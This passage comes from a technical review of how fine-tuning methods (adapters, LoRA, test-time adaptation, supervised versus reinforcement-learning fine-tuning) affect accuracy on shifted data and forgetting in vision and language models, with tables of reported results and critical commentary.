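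The methods differ more on the wildlife photographs. SAE-FT scored highest on new cameras, with 38.1 against 35.6 for full fine-tuning, but its standard deviation over three runs was 1.6. The simple penalty scored 34.7, which again suggests that holding features in place helps less when those features suit the task poorly. CaRot, which trains the network to match a running average of itself, had the best ImageNet accuracy in the comparison (83.1%) but scored far below full fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, with 40.6 on familiar cameras and 29.2 on new ones. FLYP's lead over full fine-tuning on familiar cameras shrank from four points in the original study to 1.3, and its lead on satellite images disappeared.

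*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports consistent gains on familiar and shifted data from penalising changes in the function the network computes, and further gains from combining this with averaging. Small gains like these are hard to judge because baseline results differ between papers. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), full fine-tuning of a CLIP ViT-B/16 has the same ImageNet accuracy as in Morelli and colleagues' table, 81.3%, but its average over the same four shifted sets works out at 54.5% instead of 59.1%. On ImageNet-A alone, the figures are 36.6% and 44.5%. A difference in learning rate could explain this, since such differences had little effect on ImageNet accuracy in the WiSE-FT experiments. A new method could therefore appear to gain nearly five points on shifted data merely from being compared with the weaker baseline.

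## Trials of adapters and test-time adaptation: changing only a small part of the model

Some methods freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of added ones, which changes the model less than full fine-tuning but more than linear probing. Developers mostly use these methods to save memory, but changing so little of the model might also preserve the features that make a pretrained network accurate on shifted data.

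### Bottleneck adapters and LoRA

A bottleneck adapter is a small network inserted between existing layers. It compresses a layer's output $h$ to fewer numbers, applies a simple non-linear function $\sigma$, expands the result to the original size and adds it to $h$:

$$h' = h + U\,\sigma(D\,h)$$

If $h$ has 768 numbers and the adapter compresses them to 96, the matrices $D$ and $U$ have $2 \times 768 \times 96 = 147{,}456$ weights in total.

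Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a trained term to an existing weight matrix $W$ instead:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns. $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so their product has rank at most $r$. Most versions also multiply $BA$ by a fixed constant. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of trained weights as $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer and $r = 8$, that is 65,536, compared with 16.8 million for full fine-tuning. After training, the developer can add $BA$ to $W$, so the finished network is no larger or slower than the original.

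### A low-rank change can still be large

The argument for using LoRA to preserve features starts from the fact that the added term $BAx$ depends on the input $x$ only through the eight numbers in $Ax$. The input can vary in 4,088 of 4,096 independent directions without changing those numbers, and the layer responds to that variation exactly as it did before.

But the rank limits only how many directions change, so the change in each can still be large. Suppose that $r = 1$ and every entry of $A$ and $B$ is 0.1. Every entry of $BA$ is then 0.01, which is less than the typical size of the pretrained weights if those are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1/64. Random weights largely cancel out, so $W$ lengthens an input by a factor of about 2 at most. The entries of $BA$ all have the same sign, so they add up for an input whose numbers are all equal. $BA$ lengthens that input by a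 factor of 41, and its contribution to the output would be far larger than that of the pretrained weights.

LoRA can also distort features as Kumar and colleagues describe. In the earlier linear example, full fine-tuning changed the network's response to a single input direction, which is a rank-one change that LoRA could also make. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA adds new directions to the weights, nearly at right angles to the pretrained ones, and that these cause forgetting. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) penalise large LoRA updates because such updates could amplify the effect of a typing error in a prompt, but they offer this as a motivation, not a proven cause.

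Training fewer weights can also lower accuracy on familiar data. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that, with the same training procedure, LoRA scores 0.7 to 1.9 points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

### Seven ways to fine-tune one network

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared full fine-tuning, linear probing and five methods that train only a small number of weights, starting from an image network pretrained on 14 million labelled photographs.

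| Method | What it trains | Share of the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck adapters | Small networks between the layers | 2.03% |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image | 1.19% |
| BitFit | The constants that each layer adds to its output | 0.13% |
| Compacter | Adapters with compressed matrices | 0.07% |
| (IA)³ | Factors that rescale the features | 0.07% |

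The OOD tests used DomainNet, which shows the same kinds of object in photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and quick doodles. Models were fine-tuned on one domain at a time and tested on the others. Linear probing had the lowest OOD accuracy, 61% on average, and full fine-tuning the highest, 73%. The other five methods were similar to one another. Even training 0.07% of the weights apparently avoided most of linear probing's disadvantage, so whether the features can change at all seems to matter more than how many weights change.

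The trade-off in the paper's title concerns adversarial attacks, not shifted data. On one photo collection, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% early in fine-tuning and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy reached about 90%. OOD accuracy instead rose with ID accuracy and levelled off, and both declined slightly when training ran long.

The 61% and 73% are the highest values reached during training. A developer would need labels from the new domain to know when to stop, and peak values don't show any later decline. Networks trained on photographs averaged 64% on the other domains and those trained on infographics averaged 73%, but this comparison is harder to interpret because only the second group was tested on photographs, probably the easiest domain for networks pretrained on such images.

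### Why linear probing wins in some experiments

Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on DomainNet, where linear probing was more accurate than full fine-tuning even on familiar sketches, so their pretrained features already suited the task. They also trained on only about 20,000 images, whereas the full collection has almost 100,000 per domain. With few images and good features, full fine-tuning can improve the model only a little and can still make it worse.

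A small shift favours full fine-tuning, as on CIFAR-10.1, but the size of the shift doesn't explain the two DomainNet results, because both involve a large shift from one style of picture to another. The choice of task may help explain them, because linear probing has fewer useful features to draw on when a task needs finer distinctions than the model learned in pretraining. Goyal and colleagues' wildlife and satellite experiments fit this explanation.

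### LoRA combined with other safeguards

In *LARGO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a version of LoRA in which the network learns limits on the size of $A$ and $B$ during training. They compared it with other methods on DomainNet, training on photographs, and on visual question answering (answering questions about pictures). Each pair of figures gives ID accuracy, then average OOD accuracy.

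| Method | DomainNet | Visual question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 46.9, 19.8 | 43.7, 24.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.7, 33.4 | – |
| LoRA | 72.6, 30.3 | 64.9, 40.8 |
| LP-FT | 72.8, 31.6 | 64.2, 40.4 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | – | 64.3, 40.2 |
| LARGO | 72.9, 34.3 | 65.3, 42.5 |

The question-answering test used PaliGemma, a model with three billion weights, fine-tuned on a tenth of a standard training set. All the methods used LoRA adapters with 0.38% of the model's weights. The shifted tests included reworded questions and questions that require outside knowledge. LP-FT and weight averaging, which had helped when researchers fine-tuned whole CLIP networks, scored 0.4 to 0.7 points below plain LoRA on both familiar and shifted questions. One possible reason is that PaliGemma already has an output layer that produces words, so LP-FT has no new, untrained layer to fit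 first.

These results warrant some caution because Zhang and colleagues were promoting a rival method. They used the same learning rate for every method. They also report only one score for each, so differences of half a point may be noise. They don't give PaliGemma's scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether LoRA reduced its accuracy on shifted questions.

On DomainNet, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on both familiar and shifted pictures, so training fewer weights did not protect OOD accuracy there. In the paper's table, LARGO scored 0.9 points higher than full fine-tuning on shifted pictures and 0.8 points lower on familiar ones, though the text gives its ID accuracy as 73.9%, which would mean no loss. It isn't clear that LARGO's limit on the size of the update produced the gain, because when Zhang and colleagues varied the starting limit by a factor of 10,000, average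 OOD accuracy changed by less than 0.4 points.

The two studies' DomainNet scores are also surprisingly far apart. Networks trained on photographs averaged 64% on other domains in Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' study, nearly twice the 33% for full fine-tuning in *LARGO*. *LARGO* used a smaller network, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The ranking of methods within each study is therefore safer evidence than the scores.

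### Comparisons from 2026

*PERL* (2026) gives ImageNet accuracy and the average over four shifted test sets for CLIP networks with small trained additions. One method, CoOp, learns numbers that replace words such as "a photo of a". It raised ImageNet accuracy from the zero-shot network's 66.7% to 71.5%, and the shifted average from 57.2% to 59.3%. The paper's own method reached 70.3% and just under 60%. Both methods therefore improved on the zero-shot network on familiar and shifted data, although CoOp did slightly better on ImageNet and the paper's method did slightly better on the shifted sets.

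Careful fine-tuning of a whole CLIP network can improve accuracy more on both familiar and shifted data. The method in *TRACER* (2026) raised accuracy from 68.3% to 82.8% on ImageNet and from 59.5% to 65.5% on the same four shifted sets. The comparison with methods like CoOp isn't entirely fair, because researchers usually train those on only a few labelled images per class. Still, it gives no reason to think that changing fewer weights is the best way to protect OOD accuracy when plenty of labelled data are available.

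*How Low Can You Go* (2026) tested LoRA and two smaller variants on language models solving mathematics problems. Accuracy on four unfamiliar sets of problems moved in the same direction as accuracy on the familiar ones, but by less and with more noise. With only a few trained parameters, the smallest variant kept much of LoRA's gain on some models but changed accuracy by less than two points on others.

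### Adapting to unlabelled images with Tent

Adapters need labelled examples of the new task. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a finished model to the unlabelled data it meets in use. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, do this by changing less than 1% of a network's parameters, all of them in its normalisation layers. Such a layer takes each feature $x$, subtracts its mean $\mu$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

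$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Tent recalculates them from each batch of test images, which brings features distorted by noise or fog back into their usual range. It then changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. With two classes, the entropy is 0.67 for a prediction of 60% and 40%, and 0.20 for one of 95% and 5%. Tent thus makes the network more confident. This can work because confident predictions are more often right, but the link is loose. Across 75 kinds and strengths of distortion, changes in entropy and changes in loss had a rank correlation of only 0.22.

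On distorted ImageNet pictures, recalculating the means and standard deviations alone gave 50.1% accuracy, and Tent gave 56.0%. On CIFAR-10 pictures with the strongest distortions, accuracy was 59.2% without adaptation, 82.7% with recalculated statistics and 85.7% with Tent. Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 therefore came from recalculating the statistics rather than from making the network more confident.

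Tent did not help on ImageNet-V2 or CIFAR-10.1, where the new photographs have no obvious distortion to correct. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, Tent lowered its accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%. Changing more of the network usually did not help. In Wang and colleagues' tests of which parameters to update, updating all of them never improved on the unadapted network. But on a harder shift, from computer-generated images to photographs, updating everything except the last layer raised accuracy to 60.4%, from 54.4% with Tent.

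### Why adaptation can collapse

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, found that Tent can fail or do harm when batches are small, mix several kinds of distortion, or contain too many images of one class. In each case, the batch statistics are misleading. A mean computed from only a few images is unreliable, and a single mean for foggy and noisy images fits neither. If every image in a batch shows a cow, the average response to horns is high, and subtracting it removes evidence that the animals are cows.

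Networks that normalise each image separately avoid this problem and are more stable, but they can still collapse. On images with strong noise, Niu and colleagues watched one such network gradually assign every image to the same class. Tent's objective allows this, because entropy is zero when a network always gives the same answer with complete certainty. Just before the collapse, some images produced unusually large gradients.

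The SAR method skips images whose predictions have high entropy, a filter that *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) traces to an earlier method, EATA. SAR also steers the network towards settings where small changes to them barely affect the entropy, and restores the original scales and shifts if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

### Accuracy on the original data

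Wang and colleagues report that Tent did not increase the error on the original ImageNet images. They appear to have let Tent adapt to those images, so the result doesn't show how a network would do on clear photographs after adapting to fog. A developer can avoid a lasting loss of accuracy by keeping a copy of the original parameters, but has to notice when the fog has gone and restore them.

In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared many newer methods on one CLIP network. The natural shifts in the table are ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

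| Method | What changes | ImageNet | Natural shifts | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing | 66.7% | 57.2% | 25.5% |
| TPT | The text prompt, reset after each image | 68.9% | 59.9% | 25.6% |
| R-TPT | The text prompt, with protection against attacks | 68.7% | 59.6% | 4.5% |
| TPS | The text output for each class | 70.3% | 63.0% | 27.4% |
| DoTA | Running statistics for each class, no weights | 70.7% | 62.5% | 25.8% |
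| Tent | Scales and shifts | – | 57.6% | 26.9% |
| DeYO | Scales and shifts, using only images that pass a reliability check | – | 57.9% | 35.0% |

Of the 23 methods with an ImageNet score, 20 raised it, and the other three lowered it by less than one point. Most methods also raised accuracy on natural shifts, so there is little sign of a trade-off. But these scores, too, come from adapting to the test images themselves, so they don't measure what a model loses on ImageNet after adapting to something else.

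Gains on one kind of shift poorly predicted gains on another. DeYO was the best method on distorted images but gained less than a point on natural shifts. R-TPT gained on natural shifts but failed almost completely on distorted images.

Letting changes accumulate was much more harmful. When Huang and colleagues stopped resetting TPT's prompt after each image, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and eventually reached about 3%. Methods that carry nothing over from one image to the next avoid this failure, but they can't learn from earlier images.

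Settings are also hard to choose. The best learning rate beat the worst by 5.3 points for TPT and 7.1 for TPS, more than either method's average gain on natural shifts. A developer without labels from the new source can't tell which learning rate is best.

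## Experiments on language models: new tasks, new formats and forgotten skills

It is harder to show that a question is new to a large language model than to check whether ImageNet contains sketches. Developers rarely publish their training text, and there is so much of it that ruling out a similar question is difficult. A model that solves an apparently new puzzle may have been trained on a similar one. The HANS test partly avoided this problem because it targeted gaps in MNLI, a fine-tuning set that anyone can read.

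Researchers can create a well-defined shift in two ways. They can train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves, so they know exactly what the training data lacks, or they can fine-tune a large model on a task with fixed rules and then test it under different rules. In the second case, ID accuracy is accuracy under the training rules, and OOD accuracy is accuracy under the new ones.

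Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task, which researchers call forgetting. Detecting it requires separate tests, because a model fine-tuned on a card game might follow changed rules well and still have become worse at writing code.

### Letter puzzles with known training data

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. To test how far this carries over to new problems, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on strings of letters. The models had to apply two operations to a string and write down the result of each. One operation, here called R, replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other, S, moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA.

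| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | RR | 100% | 100% |
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100% | 0.01% |
| RS | SR | 0% | 100% |

In the third row, the correct steps for APPLE are NCCYR and then APPLE again. But S followed every initial R in the training data, so a model could fit all the examples by always applying S after R, which here gives CCYRN. Zhao and colleagues report that the models applied the most similar combination from training. In the last row, the final answer is right only because R and S give the same string in either order. The study's main score requires the whole chain to be correct, so it counts these answers as failures.

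The models improved rapidly when the researchers added examples of an unseen combination, even at only 0.015% of the data. They could therefore learn the missing combination easily, but the original data did not require them to.

Results from such small models may not hold for large ones. The current version of the study includes models of up to 3 billion weights trained from scratch and fine-tuning experiments on models of 8 and 14 billion, which partly addresses this objection. The narrow training data are a more serious limitation. Training on only two operations does little to push a model towards a general rule for combining them, whereas ordinary pretraining text contains a huge variety of procedures.

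### Learning from examples in the prompt

Through in-context learning, a language model can often learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, show that the variety of training tasks affects which new ones a model can handle. They trained a model with the GPT-2 architecture on prompts that each contained points from one of three cosine curves, scaled up or down. The model could then predict points on mixtures of the three curves, which it had not seen in training. When they trained on only one curve, error rose as the test curves differed more from it.

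Kwon and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified network and linear tasks, and suggest it explains many apparent successes on unfamiliar tasks. A task can have zero probability in the training data and still be a combination of tasks the model has seen. This makes "out of distribution" hard to define even when researchers know all the training data.

Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, ask how often unusual tasks should appear in training. Let $\pi(\theta)$ be the density of training tasks at task $\theta$, and let $T$ be the number of examples in the prompt. For an ideal predictor, they prove that the expected difference between the task inferred from the prompt and the true task $\theta^*$ is at most

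$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{T}\right)$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how they measure the difference. A rarer task has a larger $\ln(1/\pi)$, so the model may need more examples to identify it. The next table calculates this term for two distributions with the same variance. One is normal, and the other is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, meaning that extreme tasks are more common.

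| Distance from the average task (standard deviations) | $\ln(1/\pi)$, normal | $\ln(1/\pi)$, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 5.42 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 6.97 |

The heavy-tailed distribution gives a much better guarantee for very unusual tasks and a slightly worse one for tasks one or two standard deviations from the average. A second theorem bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training tasks and its loss on new tasks from the same distribution. Heavier tails weaken this bound, especially when there are few training tasks.

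In experiments with linear regression and unlimited training tasks, lighter tails gave lower error under small shifts, and heavier tails did so under large ones. With few training tasks, the heavy-tailed models lost their advantage on unusual tasks.

Azizian and Hasan call the trade-off fundamental, but two upper bounds alone can't establish that. A standard Bayesian argument comes closer. The predictor with the lowest average error on tasks from one distribution uses that distribution as its prior, so a predictor tuned to another distribution generally does worse on those tasks. So when the prompt is short, no single predictor is best for both distributions. The difference shrinks as the prompt gets longer, because the examples outweigh the prior.

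### Changing the rules after fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune language models in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward, usually for being correct.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared SFT and RL on a model with 11 billion weights that accepts text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to answer with "left" or "right" instead. Two other tests kept the rules and changed the images. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had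 some SFT. The table gives OOD success rates, except in the navigation tests with new rules, where it gives the share of correct steps.

| Change in the test | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| New directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| New directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
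| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL raised OOD performance in every test, while SFT lowered it. But RL's gain on the text card game was modest and depended on how many times the model could revise its answers after feedback from an automatic checker. The gain was 6 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.5 with one. RL also failed without SFT beforehand, because the original model's rambling answers produced no useful rewards. After too much SFT, RL couldn't restore OOD accuracy.

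The 1.3% in the navigation test is below the score expected from random guessing among the allowed directions, which suggests that the model was still answering in compass directions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt replaced these words with numbers, success fell from 98% to zero. When they kept the new prompt but scored the answers by the old rules, success was 93%, so the model could still solve the puzzle but was answering in the old vocabulary. Its instructions had never varied in training, so it could fit the data without using them.

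They then replaced the four moves with random words in each training example, stating in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried training on written reasoning instead of answers alone. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban.

| Training | Original instructions | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 9% |
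| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Training on varied instructions lowered in-distribution accuracy by seven points when the model learned from answers alone, but did not lower it when the model learned from reasoning. On the card game, varied instructions raised in-distribution accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reasoning and varied instructions also beat reinforcement learning (RL) in nearly every test. The exception was a card game with five cards, where a Llama model scored 37% with RL and 23% with SFT.

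This is good evidence that fixed prompts caused much of the collapse, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL. The reasoning examples came from another model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, and they chose the best version from each training run partly by its scores on the shifted tests. Varied instructions also have limits. After training on answers with card values from 7 to 10, Qwen solved 70% of games in which the face cards counted as 7, but only 7% when they counted as 11, 12 and 13.

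### More training data and longer training

RL usually trains on several attempts at each problem, while SFT often gets a single solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, did worse. When SFT received as many solutions as RL had sampled, about 138,000 including incorrect ones, it matched RL. It did better still when 90% of the solutions came from an RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, SFT did best when trained on data that RL had helped to produce.

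The average may partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL model scored 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the fine-tuned model probably gave many answers in a form the scoring software didn't recognise.

Training time also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights on written solutions to mathematics problems. All three training runs below had 640 update steps, but the last processed eight times as many examples in total as the other two.

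| Training | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, once | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, eight times | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight times | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |

After one pass through the training examples, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, which looks like a trade-off. After eight passes, it was better than the original model at both. Very aggressive training eventually lowered accuracy on mathematics and the other tasks together. However, fine-tuning on written reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, an important problem that would not have shown up in reasoning scores alone.

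The results also depended on the quality of the solutions and the strength of the model. Training on poorer solutions lowered the 14-billion-weight model's coding score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Training on reasoning about a simple number game raised the same model's science score by nine points, but an 8-billion-weight model's by only two. This difference between the models is evidence against Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that the gap between training and test data, not the size of the model, determines success.

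RL still does better in some comparisons. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found that RL consistently beat SFT on legal translation, and cites a medical test in which RL was 8 points more accurate on shifted questions. But experimental errors can affect the ranking. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes newer methods that seemed to beat SFT followed by RL only because of software bugs. After researchers fixed the bugs, SFT followed by RL did better than the newer methods.

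### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured forgetting by fine-tuning a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then testing it on six unrelated benchmarks, including one for coding. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) at equal accuracy on the new task. RL left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT caused substantial forgetting.

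They explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers from those of the original model. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ give the probability of each answer $y$. As an invented example, consider a question with two correct answers, to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, leaving 0.2 for a wrong one. RL tends to remove the wrong answer and scale up the other two, to 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence of this new model from the original is $\ln 1.25 = 0.22$. If an SFT dataset contains only the second correct answer, training moves its probability towards 1, and the divergence towards $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Both models are always right, but the SFT model has changed much more.

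The researchers tested the explanation thoroughly on a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights had changed. SFT caused less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, so the source of the answers matters more than which of the two methods a developer uses.

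In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence damages old skills, or whether the relation holds for the largest models. Later results are less clear. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that RL forgets less, but reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and mostly negative ones on another, although each correlation came from only six models.

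### Forgetting with LoRA

LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition to frozen weights, can also reduce forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. The table gives scores on tests of earlier skills, so a higher score means less forgetting.

| New training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 0.545 | 0.617 |
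| Code, instructions with answers | 0.414 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics, instructions with answers | 0.559 | 0.567 |

LoRA preserved earlier skills much better than full fine-tuning after training on code, but hardly any better after training on mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that it does not forget less only because it learns less. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

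Developers can reduce forgetting further by mixing in text similar to the original training data and penalising KL divergence from the original model. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), this combination cut LoRA's forgetting more than sevenfold without reducing what the model learned. A stronger penalty almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the weights instead, and preserves about four points of accuracy on earlier tasks. Raising that penalty also makes the model learn less, or learn more slowly. Much of the forgetting is therefore avoidable, but nearly eliminating it can reduce accuracy on the new task.

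### ARC-AGI-3

Current models can do far better on unfamiliar tasks than these small experiments might suggest. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the environments.

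A rise of 62 points in six months is too large to be noise, and it shows that language models can handle at least some of these environments. It's unclear how the newer model succeeded. It may have learned more general ways to explore an unfamiliar environment, or its developer may have trained it on many similar ones. Keeping the test environments private prevents a model from memorising them, but developers who know the benchmark's style can build their own imitations. The same uncertainty arose with CLIP, whose high scores on sketches depended heavily on drawings in its training data.

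The score also depends on the harness around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. The model's weights were the same, so the gain can't reflect better generalisation learned in training.

The rise also doesn't show whether doing better on unfamiliar tasks means losing accuracy on familiar ones. The March and September models differ in many ways, so the comparison is about correlation across models, not how much accuracy is lost by changing one setting.
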